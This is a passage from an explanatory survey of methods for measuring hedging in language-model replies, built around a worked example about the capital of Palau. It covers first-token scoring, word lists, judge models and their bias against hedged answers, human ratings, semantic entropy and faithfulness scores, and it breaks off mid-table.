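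The opposite error is just as easy to produce. Suppose an intervention turns every "Probably Koror" into "It's probably Koror", and rewords the answers that begin with "Perhaps" in the same way. The score falls from 0.15 to 0, as if the model had stopped hedging, but the true hedging rate is still 0.57.

Adding "I" to the list of hedge words doesn't help much. The score rises to 0.45, closer to the true rate of 0.57, but only because two errors partly cancel. The score now includes the 0.10 of replies that start with "I" but don't hedge, and it still misses the 0.22 that start with "It" and do hedge. After the first intervention, the score is still 0.45, even though the true rate has fallen below that.

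### First tokens against full answers

Multiple-choice questions leave little room for different phrasings, so a single token should measure a model's answer to them much better than it measures hedging. Many benchmarks have scored models by which option letter is most probable as the first token. Two studies in 2024 checked whether that letter matched the answer the model went on to write.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and on 414 survey questions about public issues. They used four versions of the instructions, ranging from a simple request to choose an option to a demand that the answer start with a single letter. One version included an example answer. They asked each question ten times with the options in different orders. For the survey questions,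 they trained a classifier to identify the choice in the written reply, and it agreed with human labels 99% of the time.

On the survey questions, the first-token choice differed from the written answer in up to 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model, compared with 13.3% for the largest. On MMLU, the mismatch ranged from 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B to 51.4% for the smallest Llama 2 model. That model's accuracy was 41.0% when scored on its written answers and 34.9% when scored on its first tokens.

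Refusals and chatty openings such as "Sure" caused part of the gap. The smallest Llama 2 model refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios, but one letter still had a higher probability than the others, so the first-token method recorded an answer. The prompt's format mattered too. When the instructions included a sample answer ending in "C", the first-token method picked "C" about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

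In a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), including several of the same researchers, concentrated on MMLU. The rate of mismatch between the first-token answer and the written answer ranged from 10.2% for a Mistral model to 56.8% for Gemma-7b, whose accuracy was 50.8% by written answer and 30.2% by first token. The answer letter wasn't always the first token. Llama 2 models began with a space token, and Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:". Reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma made the results slightly more stable, though still less stable than the written answers. For the Mistral model, which usually started with the letter, the two methods were about equally stable when the researchers added typos or reordered the options.

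These models are now old, so the size of the mismatch is weak evidence about current ones. Its causes matter more for hedging. A multiple-choice answer comes from a short list of labels and usually appears in a predictable position, yet one-token scoring still failed whenever a model departed from the expected format. A free-form reply that might contain hedging has no expected format.

### Where one token is enough

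The Mistral result also supports using single-token targets when the format makes that token determine the choice. In the notation of the worked example, the score equals the true rate if $q_t$ is 1 for every token on the list and 0 for every other token. A researcher can often meet this condition by writing the start of the reply, called a prefill, which the model continues as if it had written the words itself.

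Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, tested prefilling on eight models and 14 benchmarks. They wanted to prevent two errors. A model may open with a word that isn't an option, as in "I believe the answer is A", or with a word that looks like an option label but isn't one, as in "A possible answer could be C". Their standard prefill was "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:".

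The prefill raised every model's average accuracy, by between 1.8 and 25.9 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B gained the most, with its MMLU score rising from 33.9% to 72.1%. The prefill adds no knowledge of the subject, so most of that improvement must come from reading out answers the model could already give. First-token scoring with a prefill often matched the accuracy of letting the model write freely and extracting its answer afterwards, with much less computation. But on a set of moral stories, Gemma-7B's score fell from 77.5% to 64.3% with the prefill.

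A single-token target is the natural choice when the question is about token probabilities themselves. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) asked models to complete a sentence about drawing a marble from a bag with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. The probability that the next word is "red" should be 50.2%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. Reading the probability directly measures the mismatch more precisely than sampling hundreds of replies would.

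Their method includes two useful precautions. They added up the probabilities of different spellings of the same word, such as "red" and "Red", and checked what share of the total probability fell on the words they were comparing. For the marble sentences, this share was almost 100% for many instruction-tuned models, but 54% for one version of Mistral 7B. A low share means the model may be continuing the sentence in some other way.

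A next-token score for hedging needs a high total probability on the listed tokens, but a high total is only weak evidence that the score is right. In the worked example, all of the probability falls on the four listed tokens, and the score is still wrong because a hedge may or may not follow "It" or "I".

Some prompts make a single token decide whether the model hedges, but they narrow the behaviour under study. If the instructions allow only "certain" or "unsure" after the answer, the token measures a stated confidence class rather than a hedge. With the prefill "The capital of Palau is", a researcher can measure exactly how the model chooses between "probably" and "Koror", but the model can still add ", I think" afterwards. The prefill may also change how often the model hedges. Kim and No found that replies forced to start with different tokens differed in content even after the first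 token was removed, so the hedging rate after an opening the researcher chose may not match the rate when the model chooses its own.

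## Scoring hedging in finished text

A researcher can score every hedge in a finished reply, wherever it appears, so "Koror, I think" and "I think it's Koror" can get the same score. The table lists the main methods for turning the wording into a number or a label, with rough estimates of the work each one needs.

| Instrument | Output | Work for 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Count of hedge words, or a rate per 100 words | Seconds of computing |
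| Trained detector | Label, or score from 0 to 1 | Minutes of computing, after people or models have labeled training sentences |
| Similarity to stock phrases | Degree of resemblance | 1,000 runs of an embedding model |
| Judge model, rating | Score from 0 to 1, or a category | 1,000 to 2,000 requests |
| Judge model, comparing pairs | Ranking of replies | 10,000 requests, if each reply appears in ten pairs and the judge sees each pair in both orders |
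| Human listeners | Probability for each claim | 5,000 ratings, with one claim per reply and five listeners |

### Word lists

Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, counted the hedge words in replies from Llama 2 models and called this count in-dialogue uncertainty. They tested whether it could separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, such as which colour of iPhone Einstein preferred. They measured this with the AUROC, which here is the chance that the reply to a random unanswerable question contains more hedge words than the reply to a random answerable one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

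The AUROC was 0.75 for models trained on human feedback and 0.69 for models without that training. A cutoff on the count flagged nearly half of the unanswerable questions while wrongly flagging 10% of the answerable ones. However, the count predicted wrong answers barely better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.53.

A raw count of hedging words also grows with the length of the reply, and a reply about Einstein's iPhone may contain "might" and "could" only because the question invites speculation.

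*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, whose word list skips markers that follow a negation, corrects for length. It scores the explanations that models give for moral verdicts, and counts confidence markers such as "clearly" as well as hedges:

$$\text{net stance} = 100 \times \frac{\text{confidence markers} - \text{hedges}}{\text{words}} .$$

A negative score means hedges outnumber confidence markers. Explanations shorter than 20 words get no score, because a single hedge would give a ten-word text a score of −10. The matching counts only whole words, so "maybe" doesn't also count as "may".

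Applied literally, the negation rule also wrongly ignores "probably" in "No, it's probably Koror", because "no" comes within three tokens of the hedge. "I'm not entirely sure, but it's Koror" scores zero because none of its words is on the list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* acknowledges that the method only partly captures multiword hedges.

The choice of words matters as much as the matching rules. In the same work, the researchers considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, but found no hedges in 200 randomly chosen uses. About two thirds were plain judgments such as "Your reaction is reasonable", so including these words would have counted firm opinions as doubt.

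Other lists are much broader. The hedge list in *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?* (2025), made for peer reviews, includes "if", "can", "clearly" and "certainly". With this list, "If the proof is correct, the bound is clearly tight" would count as having two hedges. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025) lists 65 certainty expressions separately from 70 hedging expressions, but its hedges include "relatively" and "reportedly". Under the narrower definition based on commitment, "relatively" is an approximator and "reportedly" attributes the claim to someone else.

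Researchers can also build a list of hedges from the models' replies. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* extracts hedges from model outputs, then prompts a language model to merge variants such as "possible" and "possibly" while keeping "probably" apart from "possibly" and "not certain" apart from "uncertain". This method catches phrases a researcher might not have thought of, but each merge requires another judgment about meaning.

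A list can also include a grade for each expression. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate hedging expressions, then had models rate sentences containing them, with up to 180 ratings per expression. It fits a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1, to each expression's ratings. This preserves the difference between a phrase that always gets about 0.5 and one that gets 0.2 from some raters and 0.8 from others. Looking up a phrase in such a list still takes little compute, but it doesn't show whether the phrase applies to the claim being studied.

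### Trained detectors and stock phrases

A trained detector learns from labeled sentences which wordings are hedges in context. The CoNLL-2010 shared task, a competition between research teams, was an early test of the approach. In one part, systems had to flag uncertain sentences in biomedical texts and Wikipedia articles. In another, they had to mark how much of a sentence each hedge covered, which a word list can't do. Detectors tend to fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. One trained on biomedical papers may recognize "these results suggest" and miss "if memory serves".

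*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) trains a more recent kind of detector, which outputs a confidence score instead of a label. It uses DistilRoBERTa, a small language model that takes much less compute to run than a judge model. In one version, a language model generated the training sentences, each belonging to one of five confidence classes scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. "Low" confidence is scored 0.5 and "moderate" 0.75, so a score of 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that a listener would consider the claim as likely as not.

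Embedding similarity doesn't need labeled sentences. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Ji and colleagues compared answers with stock expressions of uncertainty, including 50 about the speaker's own doubt, such as "My answer would be purely speculative". If $e(R)$ is the embedding of the reply and $e(p_j)$ that of the $j$-th of $m$ stock phrases, the score is

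$$s(R) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos\big(e(R), e(p_j)\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

Comparing a reply's embedding with those of stock phrases can recognise a hedge that appears on no word list. But an embedding also represents the topic, so a short hedge in a long reply may hardly change the score. The stock phrases also include behaviours other than hedging. "No idea, sorry" is an abstention, and a second list, meant for things nobody knows, includes requests to rephrase the question. A reply that contains no hedge may therefore score high.

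Ji and colleagues report that these scores agree closely with their judge model's. Their evidence is indirect. They used each type of score to select certain and uncertain examples, computed a direction in the model's activations from each set, and found that the directions were similar. Two scoring methods could produce similar directions and still disagree about many individual answers.

### Judge models

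A judge model reads the question and the reply, then scores the reply by following written instructions. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) used one request to have the judge divide each reply into assertions and a second to have it score each assertion's decisiveness between 0 and 1. Unlike methods that need less computation, a judge can connect a hedge to its claim and ignore the "may" in "visitors may pay in dollars", which expresses permission.

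The examples in the prompt partly determine the scale, because a judge that imitates them faithfully will reproduce any oddities in them. In the prompt that Ji and colleagues used, an answer with "I think" has a decisiveness of 0.8. An answer with "I'm not really sure about this", "I think" and "may" has 0.6, while an answer that names two possible episodes has 0.5. A listener could easily rank those last two the other way round.

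Judges also have to choose between neighbouring ratings, for example on a hypothetical scale from 0 (no hedging) to 4 (very strong hedging). Keeping only the chosen rating discards information that is available when the researcher can read the probability of each rating.

| Rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's Koror, I believe." | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| "It's Koror, but do check." | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 |

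The most probable rating is 1 for both replies. The expected score weights each rating $k$ by its probability $p_k$:

$$E = \sum_k k\,p_k .$$

The expected score is 0.65 for the first reply and 1.45 for the second, so it distinguishes two replies that have the same top rating.

A single-token measure is valid here because the format makes one token determine the rating. If some of the probability falls outside the five permitted digits, the researcher can divide each digit's probability by the total for all five. If the provider doesn't reveal the probabilities, the researcher can approximate the score by sampling the judge repeatedly at a temperature of 1 and averaging the ratings.

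An expected score doesn't correct for a judge's poor calibration. It also treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, and it hides disagreement. A judge that puts half its probability on 0 and half on 4 has the same expected score, 2, as a judge that puts all its probability on 2.

Pairwise comparison avoids the need for a scale. The judge sees two replies and picks the one that commits less to its claim. To turn many such choices into scores, researchers can use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that the judge considers reply $i$ more hedged than reply $j$ depends on the difference between their scores:

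$$P(i \text{ more hedged than } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}} .$$

If the judge picks "I could be wrong, but I think it's Koror" over "Probably Koror" in 75% of comparisons, their scores differ by about 1.1.

Judges comparing two replies sometimes favour whichever comes first. Showing each pair in both orders turns a pure preference for the first position into a tie. The scores from these comparisons also have no zero point, so they can't show whether both replies are hedged or neither is. Including an unhedged reply, such as "It's Koror.", among the candidates gives the other scores a reference point.

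### Human listeners

If hedging is defined by what a listener would infer from the wording, human ratings are the closest thing to a direct measurement. Each participant reads the question and the reply, then states the probability that a particular claim is true. Participants should judge only from the reply, so it helps to choose facts they are unlikely to know.

To save money, many studies reuse a public survey of how people interpret phrases such as "almost certain" and "about even". The survey had over 123 participants but covered only 18 expressions, which *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* calls too few to represent natural conversation. Participants also rated expressions rather than whole replies, so the survey can't show how people interpret a hedge that comes after a long, fluent explanation.

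Listeners disagree, so the average of a few ratings is imprecise. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average is about 0.09 with five listeners and 0.04 with 25. A researcher trying to detect a difference of 0.05 between two wordings would need far more than five listeners.

### One reply, three sets of scores

The following reply has 25 words and three assertions: "Palau is an island country in the western Pacific Ocean. Its capital is Koror, if memory serves. Visitors may pay for everything in US dollars." The word-list column uses the list from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. The decisiveness scores in the other two columns are invented.

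| Assertion | Hedge words found | Judge | Average listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palau is in the western Pacific | 0 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| The capital is Koror | 0 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Visitors may pay in US dollars | 1 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The word list matches one word, "may", which gives a net stance of −4. That score would correctly label the reply as hedged, but "may" expresses permission here, and the list misses the actual hedge, "if memory serves". If the model had written "can pay" instead of "may pay", the score would have been zero.

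The judge links the doubt to the right claim. It scores that claim 0.8 because an example in its prompt scores "I think" at 0.8, and "if memory serves" seems about as strong. The listeners take the phrase as a more serious warning. They also trust the claim about dollars a little less, because a speaker who has to search their memory for the capital may be wrong about the currency too.

The judge's scores for expressed uncertainty average 0.07 over the three assertions, and the listeners' scores average 0.23. Both are valid because the judge rates the speaker's certainty, while the listeners rate the claim itself.

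### Checking an instrument

Researchers usually check a scoring method by comparing its scores with human ratings, and the details of the comparison can change the result considerably. Yona and colleagues rewrote 100 model answers to include expressions such as "highly likely", and averaged their judge's scores for each expression. These averages mostly agreed with the range of probabilities people had given in a survey.

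Liu and colleagues repeated the test with 300 answers and reported correlations, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. The scoring setup from Yona and colleagues reached 0.21, or 0.06 when calculated on ranks. Liu and colleagues' own setup, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge and a revised prompt, reached 0.67, or 0.64 on ranks. Averaging may explain part of the contrast, because it removes much of the noise in individual scores. A scoring setup can therefore be good enough to rank expressions but too noisy to score single replies.

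The better correlation is probably a little higher than it would be on new data, because Liu and colleagues compared seven judge models with several prompts and kept the combination that agreed best with people. The agreement held up on a second set of 800 human-rated texts of various lengths, where the correlation was 0.68.

The gap between 0.21 and 0.67 also shows how much the choice of judge and prompt can matter. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested prompt changes on a different task, in which four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assigned blame in everyday conflicts. When the researchers changed the order of verdict and explanation, or moved the instructions to another part of the prompt, the verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time. Ratings of hedging may be steadier than moral verdicts, and a researcher can check this by scoring the same replies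 with two or three reworded prompts.

The effect of length on the score needs a separate test. Adding 25 plain words about Palau's climate to the reply above would change its net stance from −4 to −2, although the claim about the capital would be just as hedged. A judge that scores whole replies may also rate the longer reply as less hedged. The researcher can check for this by adding unrelated plain sentences and seeing whether the score for the original claim changes.

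### When the judge marks hedged answers down

Studies often use a judge model to decide whether answers are correct as well as how hedged they are, but hedging can distort the judgment of correctness. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that measures this effect. The researchers took answers that people had already marked as right or wrong, added hedges or expressions of confidence without changing the content, and asked judge models to mark the edited answers against a reference answer.

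| Judge | Right answers marked right: plain | Hedged | Wrong answers marked wrong: plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |

GPT-4 wrote the answers in this table. Two of the judges were much more likely to mark an answer wrong when it contained a hedge. They also caught more of the wrong answers as a result, so an overall accuracy figure would have hidden part of the bias. GPT-4 Turbo was slightly less likely to mark hedged answers wrong. Hedging barely changed the accuracy of human markers, which was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones, though this test used only 100 answers.

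People marked 844 of these 1,000 answers as right. At the rates in the table, GPT-4o would mark about 81% of the plain versions as right and 64% of the hedged versions. A model that learned to hedge more would therefore seem to have lost knowledge.

Comparing pairs of outputs didn't remove the bias against hedging. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's outputs beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's outputs only, its win rate fell to 22.8%. Changing the judge's prompt reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

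These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and larger ones were generally less affected, so current models may do better. More recent evidence is indirect. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini classified free-form advice by whom the advice blamed. It labeled 40% of the validation replies as giving no verdict, compared with 15–19% for human raters. According to the paper, it probably treated hedged replies as abstentions. A study of hedging that made the same error would overestimate abstention and underestimate hedging.

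One precaution is to score correctness and hedging separately. The judge first extracts the bare claim, such as "the capital is Koror", and in a new request checks only whether that claim matches the reference. In a third request, it scores the wording without access to the reference. This keeps the hedge from influencing the mark for correctness and the correct answer from influencing the score for hedging.

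### Correcting for the judge's errors

When a judge gives yes-or-no labels, a researcher can estimate its error rates on a hand-labeled sample and correct the overall hedging rate. The sensitivity is the share of hedged replies that the judge labels as hedged. The specificity is the share of plain replies that it labels as plain. If $p$ is the true hedging rate, the rate that the judge reports is

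$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p),$$

because the judge flags some hedged replies correctly and some plain ones by mistake. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} .$$

Suppose the judge labels 40% of replies as hedged, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. Then

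$$p = \frac{0.40 + 0.85 - 1}{0.90 + 0.85 - 1} = \frac{0.25}{0.75} \approx 0.33 .$$

Counting replies confirms this. Of 1,000 replies, about 333 are hedged, and the judge flags 300 of them. It also flags 100 of the 667 plain ones, for a total of 400.

The corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimated error rates. If the specificity is estimated from 100 hand-labeled plain replies, its standard error is about 0.04. With a specificity of 0.80 the corrected rate would be 0.29, and with 0.90 it would be 0.38. The formula can give a negative rate, for instance when the judge flags only 10% of replies, which suggests that the error rates don't fit the data or that the sample is too small.

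The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for all the replies being compared, but an intervention on the model can easily change them. For example, steering might cause the model to replace "probably" with "if memory serves" in many replies, while the true hedging rate stays at one third. If the judge often misses the new phrase, its sensitivity might fall from 0.90 to 0.60. It would then flag 30% of replies, and the old correction would convert this to a hedging rate of 0.20, leading the researcher to report a large drop in hedging that never happened. To avoid this, people should label a sample of replies from before the intervention and another from after it.

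### Graded scores and yes-or-no labels

Yes-or-no labels don't distinguish weak hedges from strong ones, so a study needs graded scores if its intervention may change the strength of a hedge or if it compares hedging with the model's own confidence.

A label is enough to measure how often a model hedges at all, and people tend to agree more on coarse categories than on fine ones. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, two human raters agreed 66.1% of the time when choosing among five blame categories and 88.7% of the time when judging only whether the reply blamed the narrator. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, rose from 0.57 to 0.76. These categories concerned blame, but raters could also agree less on a hedging scale with many grades.

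Labels also work well for sorting clear cases. To build contrasting sets of examples for one of their steering experiments, Ji and colleagues kept only answers with an expressed uncertainty of at most 0.05 or at least 0.9. This removed the difficult middle cases, so small scoring errors hardly mattered. The same cutoffs would be a poor way to measure a hedging rate, because they discard most mild hedges.

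It is usually best to collect graded scores and convert them to labels later, since labels can't be converted back into scores. But the choice of cutoff can change the result. If one model's hedged replies all have a decisiveness of 0.85 and another's all have 0.75, counting only replies below 0.8 as hedged makes the first model appear never to hedge. Researchers should therefore choose the cutoff on a separate sample before comparing the models.

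## Comparing the words with the model's own uncertainty

A decisiveness of 0.8 for "Koror, I think" doesn't show whether the hedge was warranted. The hedge may just be a habit if the model would name Koror every time someone asked, but it is too weak if the model would name Koror half the time and Ngerulmud the other half. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to estimate how unsure the model itself is, called its intrinsic uncertainty, and compare that with the wording.

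### Asking the same question many times

The usual estimate of the model's uncertainty is semantic entropy, which builds on the method from *Semantic Uncertainty* of sampling replies and grouping them by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) refined the measure and tested it more widely in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

Researchers typically sample the replies at a temperature of 1. Two replies belong in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. "Koror" implies nothing as a lone word, but as an answer to "What is the capital of Palau?" it implies "The capital of Palau is Koror", and the reverse also holds. The last step is to calculate the entropy over the groups:

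$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c ,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of group $c$. A researcher who can see the token probabilities adds up the probabilities of the replies in each group. Otherwise, the share of sampled replies in the group will do, and Farquhar and colleagues found that this simpler version performed about as well.

Grouping answers by meaning makes a large difference to the entropy. In an example from *Semantic Uncertainty*, a model asked about France's capital answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.94 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, but the entropy over meanings drops to 0.33.

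Now suppose ten replies to the Palau question name Koror six times, Ngerulmud three times and Melekeok once (invented numbers). Then

$$SE = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 .$$

Ten identical answers would give an entropy of 0, and ten different ones would give 2.30. The entropy also depends on which answers are judged to mean the same thing. Ngerulmud is in the state of Melekeok, so a lenient grouping might combine those two answers, which would lower the entropy to 0.67.

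Hedges also complicate the grouping. "Probably Koror" doesn't imply "Koror", so a literal test would put them in separate groups and make a model that hedges look more uncertain about the capital. Yona and colleagues avoid this by extracting the assertion from each reply, without its hedge, before comparing them.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether semantic entropy could predict wrong answers from Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models. Across 30 combinations of model and task, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time (an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings).

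Longer replies need an extra step because two samples can differ in what they cover, which isn't evidence of doubt. For example, one biography of a person may cover family and another may cover work. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions.

### From a question to a claim

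Semantic entropy describes the model's uncertainty about a question, while a hedge applies to one claim. The quantity to compare with decisiveness is therefore the model's confidence in that claim, usually the share of sampled answers that agree with it. For Koror in the example, this is 0.6. Entropy can vary a lot while this confidence stays the same:

| Split of ten answers | Confidence in the top answer | Semantic entropy |
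|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 |

If the model replies "The capital is Koror" and listeners rate its decisiveness at 0.95, the wording overstates the model's confidence by 0.35. "Probably Koror", at a decisiveness of 0.7, would overstate it by only 0.1. If the model happens to give the correct answer, "The capital is Ngerulmud", with the same decisiveness of 0.95, the wording overstates its confidence by 0.65, because only three of the ten samples agree.

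Studies differ in how they count agreement. Yona and colleagues subtract from 1 the share of samples that contradict the claim. Liu and colleagues use a judge model to classify whether each sample supports the claim, and count a sample as half if the result is unclear. Suppose the tenth reply had been "I don't know" instead of "Melekeok". Koror's confidence would be 0.7 by the first method, which doesn't count that reply as a contradiction, and 0.65 by the second, which counts it as half.

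Ten samples also give only a rough estimate. If the true confidence is 0.6, the standard error is about 0.15 with ten samples and 0.11 with 20, the number both teams used. An apparent overstatement of 0.1 in one reply could easily be noise, but averages over hundreds of questions are much more stable.

### When the samples agree on a mistake

A model trained on many old texts might answer "Koror" ten times out of ten when asked for the capital of Palau. Its semantic entropy would be 0 and its confidence 1.0, so an unhedged "The capital is Koror" would match its uncertainty perfectly and still be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, and doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

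The same limit can make a sensible hedge look like a fault. If the model always answers "Koror, though the capital may have moved since", its sampled confidence is still 1.0, so the comparison counts the hedge as unnecessary even though it would help a reader.

Answers can also vary when the model has no doubt. A model asked to name a town in Palau could give five different correct answers. Differences in precision cause a similar problem. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in one reply and to 1 October 1998 in others, and the grouping step treated these as different answers. Counting contradictions would avoid that error, since the two dates are compatible.

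Sampled confidence also depends on the temperature. If a single token decided between the three towns, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would change their probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The same wording would then overstate the model's confidence by 0.17 instead of 0.35. Sampled confidence is best understood as a measure of how steadily a model gives an answer under particular settings. It is useful for comparing replies under the same settings, but isn't enough by itself to establish what the model knows.

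### Scoring the match

For a reply with $n$ assertions, Yona and colleagues combine the two quantities into a score they call faithfulness:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \mathrm{dec}(A_i) - \mathrm{conf}(A_i) \right| .$$

In their Barack Obama example, suppose the decisiveness is again 1.0 for his profession and 0.4 for his birth year, and the model's confidence is 1.0 for the profession and 0.6 for the birth year (invented numbers). The gaps are 0 and 0.2, and the score is 0.9. The absolute value treats overstatement and understatement alike, so researchers who care about the direction of the error need to keep the signed gaps.

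Easy questions can inflate a simple average of this score. A model that never hedges has an average faithfulness equal to its average confidence, which may be 0.9 on easy trivia. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the replies into ten bins by confidence and give each bin equal weight, so a model that never hedges scores about 0.5.

A 2024 study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models on two sets of factual questions, scoring how well the decisiveness of each answer matched the model's confidence in it. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, and the scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. Instructions to hedge when uncertain helped a little. The best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure people and places. Even there, decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated, because the models hedged some answers they gave consistently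 and stated others flatly even though those answers changed from sample to sample.

All of these models are now out of date, but later studies still use the score, and it has a property that affects how to interpret them. A model can beat 0.5 without its hedges tracking its confidence at all. If every reply has the same decisiveness $d$, and confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected score is

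$$1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2} .$$

This score equals 0.50 for a model that is always fully decisive, 0.66 for one that words every answer at a decisiveness of 0.8, and 0.75 for one that words every answer at 0.5. So a model that put the same "I think" in front of every answer could score 0.66. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 shows that the model hedges more, but only the correlation between decisiveness and confidence can show whether it hedges on the answers it is less confident in.

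### Prompting models to report their doubt

In 2025, Liu and colleagues used this score to compare 16 models on ten datasets of factual, mathematical, scientific and common-sense questions. The models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without instructions about uncertainty, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts for each dataset. The exact wording of the prompt made little consistent difference.

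Some scores were far below 0.5, including 0.00 for Gemini 2.0 Flash on one dataset. Wording unrelated to confidence can't produce scores this low if every level of confidence is represented, so either the models hedged in the wrong places or some levels were missing. Either problem could also explain a result for existing calibration methods, in which adding a prompt designed to match stated confidence to accuracy lowered the scores of four models from between 0.51 and 0.62 to between 0.17 and 0.29.

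The MetaFaith method uses one language model to write instructions for another. The instructions describe the second model as good at sensing its own uncertainty, and the most effective version adds examples of hedged language. The instructions go into the system prompt, which the second model reads before the user's question, so the method needs no training and works on models whose internals are private. It raised average scores by up to 0.30 over no instructions, and by up to 0.24 over a simple request to express uncertainty. Human raters preferred the MetaFaith replies to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

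A further experiment on PopQA separated the description of the model's self-awareness from the examples of hedging:

| Model | Simple request | Examples of hedging only | Full MetaFaith prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

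For three of the four models, the examples account for most of the gain, although Liu and colleagues conclude that the description is crucial. The best scores are no higher than a model could get by wording every answer at 0.5. The models probably didn't do exactly that, but the scores alone don't show whether much of the improvement came from hedging more often rather than more selectively.

### A private code for confidence

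These comparisons assume that a hedge means what people take it to mean. A model could use hedges consistently in its own way, for example by writing "perhaps" whenever its confidence is about 0.9. People would misread it, but anyone who knew how the model used each hedge could recover its confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, from May 2026, tested for this kind of consistency using 13 models and 11 datasets.

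The central quantity is marker internal confidence, the model's average sampled confidence over all the sentences in which it uses a given marker:

$$\mathrm{MIC}_E = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s \,\ni\, E} \mathrm{conf}(s) ,$$

where $S$ is the number of sentences that contain marker $E$. If "perhaps" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0, its marker internal confidence is 0.9. The researchers told the models to use at most one marker per sentence, and treated the absence of a hedge as a marker of its own.

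A model's own way of using hedging markers is only useful if it carries over to new questions. The researchers calculated the model's average confidence for each marker on one set of questions, used it to predict the model's confidence in other sentences with the same marker, and recorded the average error. They also measured how widely the averages varied between markers, as the standard deviation divided by the mean, and whether the markers ranked in the same order across datasets.

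| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Spread between markers | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
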